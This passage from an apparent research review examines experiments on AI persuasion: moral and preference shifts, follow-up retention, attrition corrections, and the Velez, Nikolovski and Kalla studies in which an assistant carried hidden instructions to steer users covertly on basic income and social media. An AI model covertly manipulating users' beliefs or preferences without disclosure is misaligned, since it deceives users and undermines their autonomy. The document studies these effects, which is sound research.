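| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Chance alone could produce changes that look like persuasion in this design. Unusually low ratings tend to be higher the second time and unusually high ones lower, and the chatbot always pushed in the direction that chance would move them. The unrelated control conversations may not reveal this effect, because their average rating is close to the middle of the scale, where rises and falls cancel out. If control ratings that began at 7.5 fell to 7.2, and an equal number that began at 3.5 rose to 3.8, the control average would not move. The relevant comparison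 is between persuasive and control conversations about acts with the same first rating. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out the chance explanation. They also say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

New beliefs about the case could explain these shifts more easily than they could explain the shifts in the dilemma study, because a one-sentence description of a manager leaves out almost everything. A chatbot arguing for leniency might suggest that the relative had been ill, and one arguing for strictness might describe the colleague who lost the promotion. The participant would then be judging a different act by the same standards.

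Participants also rated how severely the person should be punished, and those ratings changed little and inconsistently. If people had come to see an act as less harmful, they should also have wanted less punishment, so this result counts somewhat against the factual explanation, and equally against a deep change in values. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions to the chatbot mentioned only immorality, so people may have adjusted only the answer that the conversation was about.

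### A month of talking with ChatGPT

The largest of these studies measured a preference about AI itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a trial run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters, or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick a chatbot, a person online, a person face to face or "no preference", and could tick more than one.

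| Conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The non-personal group makes a good control because its members used ChatGPT just as regularly and hardly changed their answers. Compared with them, people in the other two groups became more likely to choose AI. Only the personal group's preference for a human fell significantly more than the control group's, though nearly three quarters of the personal group still wanted a human.

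Some of the difference may come from who stayed in the study. The analysis includes 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed daily tasks or surveys. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot dropped out more often when assigned a personal topic, those who remained would look more enthusiastic than the full group. Shi and colleagues also relied on what people said they would do, and did not track whom they turned to in daily life.

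Two shorter experiments in the same paper suggest that information explains at least part of the shift. Participants first rated how supportive, non-judgmental and confidential they expected an AI and a human stranger to be, and how good they expected each to be at giving advice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss an emotional experience with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked with an AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked with a person.

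Their expectations also changed, as people who talked with the AI found it better than they had expected. They raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.07 points on a 7-point scale, and their rating of how non-judgmental it was by 0.52. These were also the two beliefs that best predicted whom people had initially wanted to talk with.

An invented example shows that changes of this size are enough to change a choice. Suppose a woman gives emotional support a weight of 0.7 and freedom from judgement a weight of 0.3. She rates a human listener 5 on both, so the human is worth 5 to her. She rates an AI 4 for support and 6 for freedom from judgement, so it is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6, and she chooses the human. If a chat raises her ratings of the AI by 1 and 0.5 respectively, the AI becomes worth 5.45 and she switches. She would also switch if her ratings stayed the same but the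 weights changed to 0.4 and 0.6, because the AI would then be worth 5.2.

Before the conversation, Shi and colleagues asked people how important each quality was to them. These importance weights measure preferences, while the ratings measure beliefs. Asking the same question again after the conversation would show whether the weights had changed too.

New beliefs about AI don't explain one result of the month-long trial so well. Fewer people in the personal group wanted to confide in a human at the end, though talking with ChatGPT teaches people little about other humans. They may have started to value human company less when they want to confide in someone. But people who have found one good listener may also just stop selecting a second one on the questionnaire.

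The way ChatGPT responded may have influenced users' choices. Each standard-deviation increase in how often it validated a user's feelings was associated with about twice the odds of the user choosing AI at the end, controlling for their first answer and assigned topic. But people who open up more also give a chatbot more feelings to validate, so this correlation doesn't establish that validation caused the shift.

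### Which changes of preference are legitimate

Knowing whether an AI changed someone's beliefs or preferences does not settle whether it did anything wrong. Lying to someone about a fund is wrong even if their preferences stay the same, while a teacher who gets a child to love music has changed a preference for the better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a rubric for spotting conversations in which an AI distorts a user's values. Under this rubric, it is not distortion if someone's moral view rested on a factual mistake and they adjust it after learning the facts. Changes in values are harder to judge when there was no mistake to correct.

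One proposal is to compare a person's preferences with those they would have developed without the AI's influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, applied this to software that picks what to show people, such as a video feed. They define a "natural" shift as the way a user's tastes would develop if the feed were random, and they penalise a system for moving tastes away from that path. The penalty is how much the user now values the items shown, minus how much they would have valued the same items after a natural shift. If a feed has turned someone into a keen gardener who values each gardening video at 8, but they would have valued it at 3 after a random feed, each video adds 5 to the penalty. In simulations, systems trained with the penalty avoided manipulative shifts and still held users' attention.

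Ashton and Franklin object that the gardener may be delighted. They argue that only a person's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences, can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, and one of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. On this view, the shift is welcome if a system gets him to enjoy mushrooms, but unwelcome if it makes someone more fond of films they wish they didn't enjoy. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could warn people how a recommendation might change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content.

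Franklin and colleagues add that people care how their preferences change. They may accept a new taste that grew out of learning or experience but reject the same taste if someone produced it by a method they didn't notice. An assistant with a hidden incentive would fail that test even if the user ended up happy with the product.

Meta-preferences aren't enough on their own, however, because a system might change them first and then change everything else with permission, as Ashton and Franklin concede. Finding out what they are is also a practical problem. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, points out that clicks mostly record quick reactions, and recommends asking people directly about their considered preferences. Franklin and colleagues also say that a weak wish about what to want should not automatically override a strong want.

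A deeper difficulty is that people disagree with their past and future selves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. They modelled such cases by letting a person's score for the same action vary with their state of mind, then compared eight rules for deciding which state's scores count.

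The main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Suppose an assistant tries to maximise the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment. Showing him the first theory scores −100 because he hates it, but it also makes him a believer, so each later theory scores +100. After three theories the total is +100, so the assistant does best by converting him. If only his final view counts, conversion becomes attractive even sooner.

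Counting only a person's initial view doesn't work either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man, Bob, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but would hate it if he became one. An assistant faithful to his first ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Their most cautious rule lets the assistant act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as if the assistant had done nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies the rule. They conclude that there may be no clean solution, and that designers will have to choose between excessive caution and contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

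That pessimism goes too far in Bob's case, because the model combines his beliefs, preferences and emotions into a single state of mind. If they are separated, Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories looks like the man's enthusiasm for the risky fund, because it presumably depends on thinking that the theories are true. If accurate information would return him to his old view, his later preferences have much less claim to count. Separating information from preferences doesn't resolve the poet's case, because he already knows that he may be unhappy, and no correction will settle whether his ambition or his later misery should count.

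Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* does track beliefs separately. They complain that the cautious rule would often tell an AI to do nothing, and argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Instead of choosing one self to obey, they propose five limits on how an AI may change a person:

- It should not set someone's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments and values.
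- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back.
- Their preferences should not move too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- The AI should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that their preferences depend on.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The limits partly make up for gaps in one another. After his conversion, Bob would endorse it, but the rule against factual error would still forbid it. Kanwal and Tran apply that rule only to facts, not to moral disagreement, so it does not help with Lyu and colleagues' chatbots. A chatbot that gradually made someone more utilitarian without stating anything false could stay within all five limits, as long as the person was content afterwards. Whether it did would depend on how much change is too much, and Kanwal and Tran leave the thresholds and the baseline open. They also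 admit that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

Researchers can at least find out which changes are in dispute. In a trial like the one with ChatGPT, they could ask people at the start whether they would like to become more willing to confide in an AI. At the end, they could show each person how their answers had changed and ask whether they were glad. If someone didn't want the change beforehand and regrets it afterwards, few of these writers would defend the change. If someone didn't want it but is now glad, they are in Bob's position, and researchers could then check whether they would still be glad after learning who can read their conversations and having any other mistakes corrected.

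## Following people up after weeks and months

An opinion that shifts during a ten-minute chat may shift back within days. Researchers check this by asking the same people the same questions weeks or months later. *Retention* is the share of the immediate effect that remains at the later measurement.

### How to calculate retention

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, divide the effect at follow-up by the effect right after the conversation. Both effects are differences from a control group, and leaving that group out can change the ratio a lot.

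Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, had 375 adults rate 16 myths about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A computer then assigned each person to discuss their most strongly held myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to read a textbook-style passage about it, or to chat with the same model about something unrelated. The averages below are for people who answered every survey.

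| Average belief in the myth | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

Among people who discussed their myth, belief fell by 38.9 points at once and was still down 34.1 points two months later. In the control group, who had an unrelated chat, belief fell by 3.7 points at first and was down 13.7 points after two months. The difference between the groups shrank from 35.1 points to 20.3 (calculated before rounding), so 58% of the effect lasted. Without the control group, the figure would have been 88%. Belief probably fell in the control group because each person's myth was the one they had rated highest out of 16, and unusually high ratings tend to fall the next time.

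Corbett and Tangen found the AI ahead of the textbook by 9.8 points right after, 12.2 points at ten days and 8.1 points at two months. The last figure is not statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the first, so the estimates hardly support their conclusion that the AI's advantage had diminished by two months.

Retention is also unreliable when the immediate effect is small, because it divides one uncertain estimate by another. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Right afterwards, the two groups' preferences differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher with the AI for Harris than with the AI for Trump, and over a month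 later the difference was 3.0 points. The share who said they would vote for Trump was 2.2 points higher with the AI for Trump at first, but only 0.04 points higher at the follow-up. By these figures, retention was 97% for Harris and 2% for Trump. But each follow-up estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the contrast is very weak evidence that one effect lasted longer than the other.

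For candidate preference, Lin and colleagues' main estimate of retention is 34%. It comes from a different method, which asks how much of each person's own change was still there later:

later change = a + b × immediate change + c × first rating

Here *b* is the retention. The researchers prefer this method because their simulations show it is better at detecting small lasting effects. But *b* can be large even if the AI persuaded nobody. Suppose people's opinions never change, but every rating contains some random error. The best guess at someone's third rating is then roughly the average of the first two, so the second rating gets a weight of about a half and *b* comes out near 50%. The simulations had no such error in the first two ratings, so they could not have revealed the problem. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids it and gives a retention of 26%, or about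 0.75 points, which is not significantly different from zero.

### Conspiracy theories, political issues and refugees

The most durable large effect so far comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then spent about eight minutes discussing it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that talked about something else, and it had not changed significantly from that level ten days or two months later.

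Effects on political opinions have faded faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, followed up British adults a month after they had discussed a political issue with GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the effect remained in one set of chats and 42% in another. The conversations had initially been 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than a written message from the same model. That implies an immediate effect of about 10 points, of which about 4 remained after a month.

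In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) had an AI guide some British participants through imagining themselves as refugees, for example arriving at a border crossing. Right afterwards, these participants were 7.7 points more willing to support refugees than people who had chatted about cats and dogs, and two weeks later they were 5.9 points more willing. Their support for refugee policies was 7.6 points higher at first and 9.6 points higher after two weeks, a retention of 126%. Neither two-week effect was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Three other kinds of conversation, including one that corrected factual errors about refugees, had no significant effect even at first.

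These estimates are imprecise partly because the researchers chose not to ask for anyone's opinion before the conversation. They wanted to prevent people from anchoring on an earlier answer, but this meant they could not subtract the large differences in opinion that people arrived with.

### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The longest follow-up comes from the paper with the Save the Children experiment. In its first three studies, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders on ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. Most people took part more than once,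 on different issues, so 4,055 participants produced 16,088 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
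| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament had started with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four were world champions, and together they chose which policies everyone would argue for. Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two studies, and none was higher than the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

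For the second study, the debaters practised with a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

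Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked better. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words. When the researchers limited it to roughly 50 words after a minute and a half, about the length and pace of a debater's messages, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But claims, words and speed all changed together, so the experiment shows that limiting the AI's output removed its lead, without establishing that the drop in claims was the cause.

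In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 but remained statistically significant.

### The follow-ups compared

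| Topic | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retained | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | 16.8 points | No detectable change | About 100% | 86% |
| Psychology myths | 2 months | 35.1 points | 20.3 points | 58% | 87% |
| British political issues | 1 month | About 10 points | About 4 points | 36–42% | – |
| US presidential candidates | Over 1 month | 2.9 points | About 0.75 points (not significant) | 26% | 84% |
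| Support for refugees (role-play) | 2 weeks | 7.7 points | 5.9 points (not significant) | 77% | 94% |
| Intellectual humility (7-point scale) | 2 weeks | 0.19 points | 0.19 points | About 100% | 87% |
| British policies, AI persuaders | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% | 69% |
| British policies, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not significant) | 5% | 69% |

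The moral judgements in Lyu and colleagues' dilemma study would fall in the upper half of this range at two weeks, and the donations to Save the Children would fall near the bottom at four and a half months.

Retention seems to be highest for beliefs about facts and lowest for political opinions, though the delays differ too much to rank them properly. The two British political rows are easier to compare. If the effect on opinions shrank by 60% every month, only 1% of it would remain after five months and about 0.01% after ten. The AI's effect retained 14%, which is far more. Although the models and participants were different, most of the effect seems to fade within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer.

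### People who do not come back

Follow-ups usually lose between a twentieth and a third of the participants, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 people have a persuasive chat about a policy and 100 others have a control chat, and half of each group supports the policy beforehand. A month later, 80 people from the persuasive group return, and 48 of them support the policy. Of the control group, 90 return, and 45 of them support it.

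| What the researchers assume about the missing people | Persuasive chat | Control chat | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| They resemble those who returned | 48 of 80 (60%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 10 points |
| They went back to their first answer | 58 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 8 points |
| Worst case for the chat | 48 of 100 | 55 of 100 | −7 points |
| Best case for the chat | 68 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 23 points |

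As a check, Costello, Pennycook and Rand made the second assumption, that the 14% who didn't return had gone back to their original belief. The effect would still have been 12.7 points. The same assumption lowers Lin and colleagues' 34% to 25%. This assumption is cautious but doesn't give a true lower limit, since some of the missing people could have come to believe the theory more strongly than before.

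The worst and best cases are true limits, but they are often too far apart to be useful. *Lee bounds* are narrower because they deal only with the difference in return rates. In the example, 90 people returned after the control chat and 80 after the persuasive one. If a persuasive chat can discourage people from returning but never encourages them to, ten of the 90 control returners would have stayed away after a persuasive chat, though nobody knows which ten. If all ten supported the policy, control support among the rest is 35 of 80, or 44%, and the effect is 16 points. If all ten opposed it, control support is 45 of 80, or 56%, and the effect is 4 points. The effect on people who would return after either chat lies between 4 and 16 points.

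Corbett and Tangen lost 11% of the people who discussed their myth and 20% of those who had the unrelated chat, so the same correction removes about a tenth of the people who returned from the first group. If that group's ratings were roughly normally distributed, with the spread the paper reports, this would move its average by about 6 points up or down. The two-month effect would then be between 14 and 26 points, which is still large.

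In the study of debaters and canvassers, 31% of participants did not re-rate any policy. Worst-case limits on the average effect would run from about −30 to +32 points, which is too wide to test an effect of 1.9 points. If the effect had vanished among the missing people, the average across everyone would be about 1.3 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that people returned at similar rates after talking with an AI or a human, and that the AI's lead remained under both Lee-style bounds and reweighting, which counts returners more heavily if they resemble people who left. Similar return rates are reassuring, but the two groups of returners could still differ if one kind of persuader put off opponents of the policy and the other put off supporters.

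### Does persistence show that a change was sincere?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. They are mostly right, but each of the usual alternative explanations is worth checking.

People might remember their earlier answer and repeat it. This is a concern after ten days, particularly in the conspiracy study, where each person rated a summary of their own theory and a drop from 90 to 40 would be memorable. It is much less of a concern after ten months, for someone who had discussed several policies and rated each on three separate scales. Bashardoust and colleagues left out the first rating, but this removes only part of the problem, because participants could still remember the rating they gave straight after the chat.

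The same researchers also run the follow-up, and they ask about the issues that people discussed. Anyone who remembers the conversation can work out which answer would suit the researchers. Lin and colleagues' participants didn't have to, because the researchers told them at the end of the first session that the AI had been trying to influence their choice of candidate. A concealed follow-up would deal with this problem better than a longer delay.

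In Mahjabin and Baten's experiment, an AI taught people that intellectual humility means knowing the limits of your knowledge, listening to opposing views and changing your mind when the evidence changes. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about how humble they were. Their scores hadn't faded at all two weeks later. They may have become lastingly humbler, or they may only have remembered what a humble person would say.

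Even if every lasting change is sincere, retention doesn't reveal how much of the *immediate* effect was. Let *S* be the sincere part of the AI's 12.9 points, *P* the polite part, and *r* the share of sincere change that survives until the follow-up. If politeness disappears completely, then

S + P = 12.9 and r × S = 1.9.

If sincere changes of opinion never fade (*r* = 1), only 1.9 points of the first 12.9-point effect were sincere. If half of the sincere change survives, 3.8 points were sincere. If about 15% survives, all 12.9 points were. The follow-up is compatible with all three cases, so it is good evidence that some people changed their minds but almost no evidence about what share of the first effect was sincere.

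In the conspiracy study, the effect had hardly faded two months later. Politeness could account for much of it only if people were still equally polite at that point, which is possible but not very likely.

### Does decay show that it was not?

People can sincerely change their minds and later change them back, most often because they forget what persuaded them. A participant who read 37 claims about a policy in 15 minutes won't remember many of them months later.

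New arguments can also dilute the AI's effect on an opinion without the person forgetting anything. Suppose a woman's view of a policy is the average of everything she has heard about it, scored from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). She has heard ten points that average 50. An AI adds five that she scores at 90, so her view rises to (10 × 50 + 5 × 90) / 15 = 63. Over the next few months, she hears 20 more points that again average 50, and her view falls to 56. She still accepts everything the AI told her, but more than half of its effect has gone.

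This might help to explain why political opinions fade faster than conspiracy beliefs. British newspapers argue about policy every day, but someone who has given up a theory about the moon landing may not hear a new argument for it for months. Psychology myths are somewhere in between. Corbett and Tangen cite research in which more than 90% of teachers believed that pupils have distinct "learning styles", so a person who drops that myth will probably hear it again from someone they trust. Bashardoust and colleagues make a similar point about people returning to their everyday social surroundings, and Festinger also guessed that this was why new opinions fade.

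Debriefing may erode opinions too. Lin and colleagues told participants not to regard the AI's messages as impartial advice. After that, a voter who had been sincerely persuaded could reasonably have discounted what the AI had said.

When the effect fades is more informative than whether it fades, because politeness should disappear soon after the conversation, while forgetting and dilution take longer. In the myth study, people who had discussed their myth believed it slightly less after ten days than right after the chat, and their belief rose only between ten days and two months. The gap to the control group narrowed in the first ten days, but only because the control group's belief was falling. If politeness had been wearing off, belief among people who had discussed their myth should have risen in those ten days, unless they still felt just as much need to be polite to the researchers.

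There is no such evidence for the British policy studies, which had one follow-up after many months. A fast early loss would be consistent with people having agreed out of politeness, but people also forget fastest at first. The human persuaders' effect faded at least as completely as the AI's, so the cause isn't specific to talking with a machine.

### The elaboration likelihood model

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a theory of which changes last, called the *elaboration likelihood model*. It assumes that people sometimes think hard about a message and sometimes rely on shortcuts, such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. They think harder when they care about the subject and have the time and knowledge to weigh what they are told. The model predicts that opinions formed by careful thought will last longer, survive opposing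 arguments better and have more influence on what people do.

The conspiracy study fits this well. People chose a theory they believed, gave their own reasons for it, and got a reply to those reasons.

The debater results fit the model less well. There are good reasons to expect that people thought less carefully about what the AI told them. Its messages were about five times as long as the debaters' and arrived at once, which may have left people less chance to object. Tomaino has found that people argue back less against an AI. Participants were also bad at spotting errors, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore thought the AI's effect might fade faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5%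 of the human persuaders'.

Those two percentages are too uncertain to show that the AI's effect was more durable. Dividing the confidence intervals at follow-up by the immediate effects gives a range of 3% to 26% for the AI and −15% to 26% for human persuaders. The AI's remaining lead is slightly more informative. Because the human persuaders had a smaller immediate effect, they would have had to retain 12.9 / 7.3 = 1.8 times the AI's share to draw level, and they did not draw level. They could still have retained a slightly larger share than the AI, as predicted. If the AI had retained 14% and the human persuaders 17%, the AI's lead would have been 0.6 points, which is just inside its confidence interval of 0.5 to 2.4.

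The argument's other weakness is that it assumes people thought less when they talked with the AI, though nobody measured how hard they thought. They felt they had learned more from the AI at full speed than when it was slowed down, and rated its arguments as stronger. They may have argued back less because they weren't thinking, or because they thought about the arguments and found little to object to. Only the first should make an opinion short-lived. Tomaino's finding may not apply here either, since these participants weren't told that they were talking with an AI. And although a long list of claims can work as a shortcut, it is also more likely to include one that answers a particular person's doubt.

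A fairer test would compare the AI at full speed with the same AI slowed down, on the same subject, so that people have time to object. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the slower version retains a larger share of its effect. The data from the second study are not precise enough to check this. The slowed AI's effect was about 9.7 points, so at 14% retention only 1.4 points would be left, and the margin of error was 1.5 points even for all the human persuaders combined.

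## Measuring an assistant's influence in ordinary use

In the follow-up studies, people heard a persuasive case because researchers had arranged it. The researchers chose the subject and recruited people to discuss it. Someone who uses an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets may never raise the subject on which a company or government wants to influence them. Across all users, what matters is

average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached.

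A survey experiment gives the chat to everyone in the treatment group, so it measures the chat's effect but not how many users have such a chat in ordinary use. If a chat moves attitudes by 0.36 SD but only one user in 20 has it, the average effect across all users is 0.018 SD.

### Eight weeks with a steered assistant

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what a subtler version would do.

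The researchers built a chat platform that worked much like ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. They invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could import a summary of their preferences from the assistant they already used, and had four weeks to get used to the new one. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks, and paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

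For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was told to add one or two sentences on the subject, at most once per conversation, when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. A second model deleted closing paragraphs that raised the subject clumsily. Another 1,106 people used an ordinary assistant throughout. The remaining 632 also used an ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive chat about basic income during the final survey.

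The researchers expected the steered assistant to mention basic income to nearly all its users, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third of them. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the steered group had seen at least one mention.

Before the launch, the researchers tested the instruction by replaying 100 opening messages from real conversations. The assistant raised basic income in 30% of conversations when it was arguing in favour and 23% when it was arguing against. In live use, it did so in 3.4%. The replayed messages came from weeks when the researchers were setting tasks such as looking up economic data, which may explain some of the difference. A rate measured on chosen prompts can be several times higher than the rate in ordinary use, even when the prompts come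 from real users.

| | Eight weeks of quiet steering | One open chat |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes to basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |
| Rated as "trying to persuade", compared with an unsteered chatbot | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |

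The quiet effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the researchers' preregistered test, which was only for movement in the direction the assistant argued. In seven weekly surveys during the study, the researchers detected no effect and no sign of one building up, but each survey had a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04 SD, about as large as the final effect.

### Adjusting for exposure

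The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone assigned to the steered assistant, including people it never tried to persuade. To estimate the effect on those it reached, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla divided by the rise in exposure. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the steered assistant raised the share who had at least one conversation in which it argued its side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% mainly because some mentions of basic income did not argue the assigned side. The calculation is

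0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD,

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

Dividing in this way assumes that having the steered assistant did not make anyone meet the argument *less* often, which is safe here because hardly anyone in the other groups met it. It also assumes that the steered assistant could change attitudes only through conversations in which it argued its side. This is more doubtful, because someone who read a hedged mention of basic income counts as unreached but may still have been influenced by it. The calculation would then attribute their change in attitude to the people counted as reached, and 0.07 would be too high. If every mention counts as exposure, exposure rises by at most 60 percentage points and the effect per person reached is at least 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 SD.

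Either way, the estimate applies only to people who would encounter the argument if their assistant were steered, probably those who talk to the assistant about money and work. It also combines people who encountered the argument once with people who encountered it several times.

The open chat had about ten times the effect of quiet steering. Only about half of the quiet-steering group met the argument, which accounts for a factor of two. After adjusting for this, the open chat's effect was still about five times as large, so a company that doubled the reach of its quiet steering would still have far less effect than the open chat.

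To test whether meeting the argument more often increased its effect, the researchers used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. This is weak evidence that repetition makes no difference. If the effect were exactly proportional to the number of conversations, it would be about 0.053 SD in the top third and 0.022 SD in the bottom third. The margin of error for the whole sample was 0.035 SD, so the study could not have detected a difference of 0.03 SD between thirds.

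### Is the open chat a fair comparison?

The open chat had several advantages besides its arguments. People answered the same three questions about basic income just before it began and minutes after it ended, all in one survey. They also recognised the chat as an attempt to persuade them, so demand effects may have inflated its result.

To explain the whole of the remaining gap, demand would have to account for 0.29 SD, the difference between 0.36 SD and the adjusted 0.07. That is about as much as de Quidt and colleagues got by openly asking for higher or lower answers as a favour, assuming the two requests were equally powerful. Such strong pressure isn't impossible after several minutes of argument, but their weaker messages had much smaller effects.

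Timing also affects the comparison, because some of the steered assistant's arguments were weeks old when people answered the final survey. If the open chat's effect had faded like that of the British political conversations, which kept 36% to 42% of their effect after a month, it would have fallen to between 0.13 and 0.15 SD, only about twice the adjusted effect of quiet steering. The researchers had planned a survey four weeks later that would have shown how long the open chat's effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the effect of quiet steering was so small.

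The effect of steering was larger among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income within 24 hours of the final survey. It was 0.10 SD in this group, or 0.14 SD after adjusting for exposure. But the steered assistant raised basic income in only 11% of conversations with an opening, so most of these people had probably not seen the argument that day. The larger effect therefore doesn't establish that the arguments worked and then wore off within days. These people may have been heavier users, or more interested in economics.

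Length is the simplest explanation for much of the remaining difference. The passages naming basic income were about four times as long in the open chat, where the whole conversation was also about that subject and the assistant could answer objections.

### A covert instruction on a chosen subject

A test on the same platform helps separate the effect of secrecy from that of brevity. In July 2026, before the basic income experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They had given it one of two hidden instructions, either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account.

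The one-sided instruction moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, and three weeks later the effect was still 0.101 SD. So an assistant that hides its aim can clearly shift attitudes when people spend a conversation on the subject. The effect was about five times that of asides about basic income, but the comparison is rough because the topics differ and the other group heard a balanced account instead of nothing. The test was also not preregistered.

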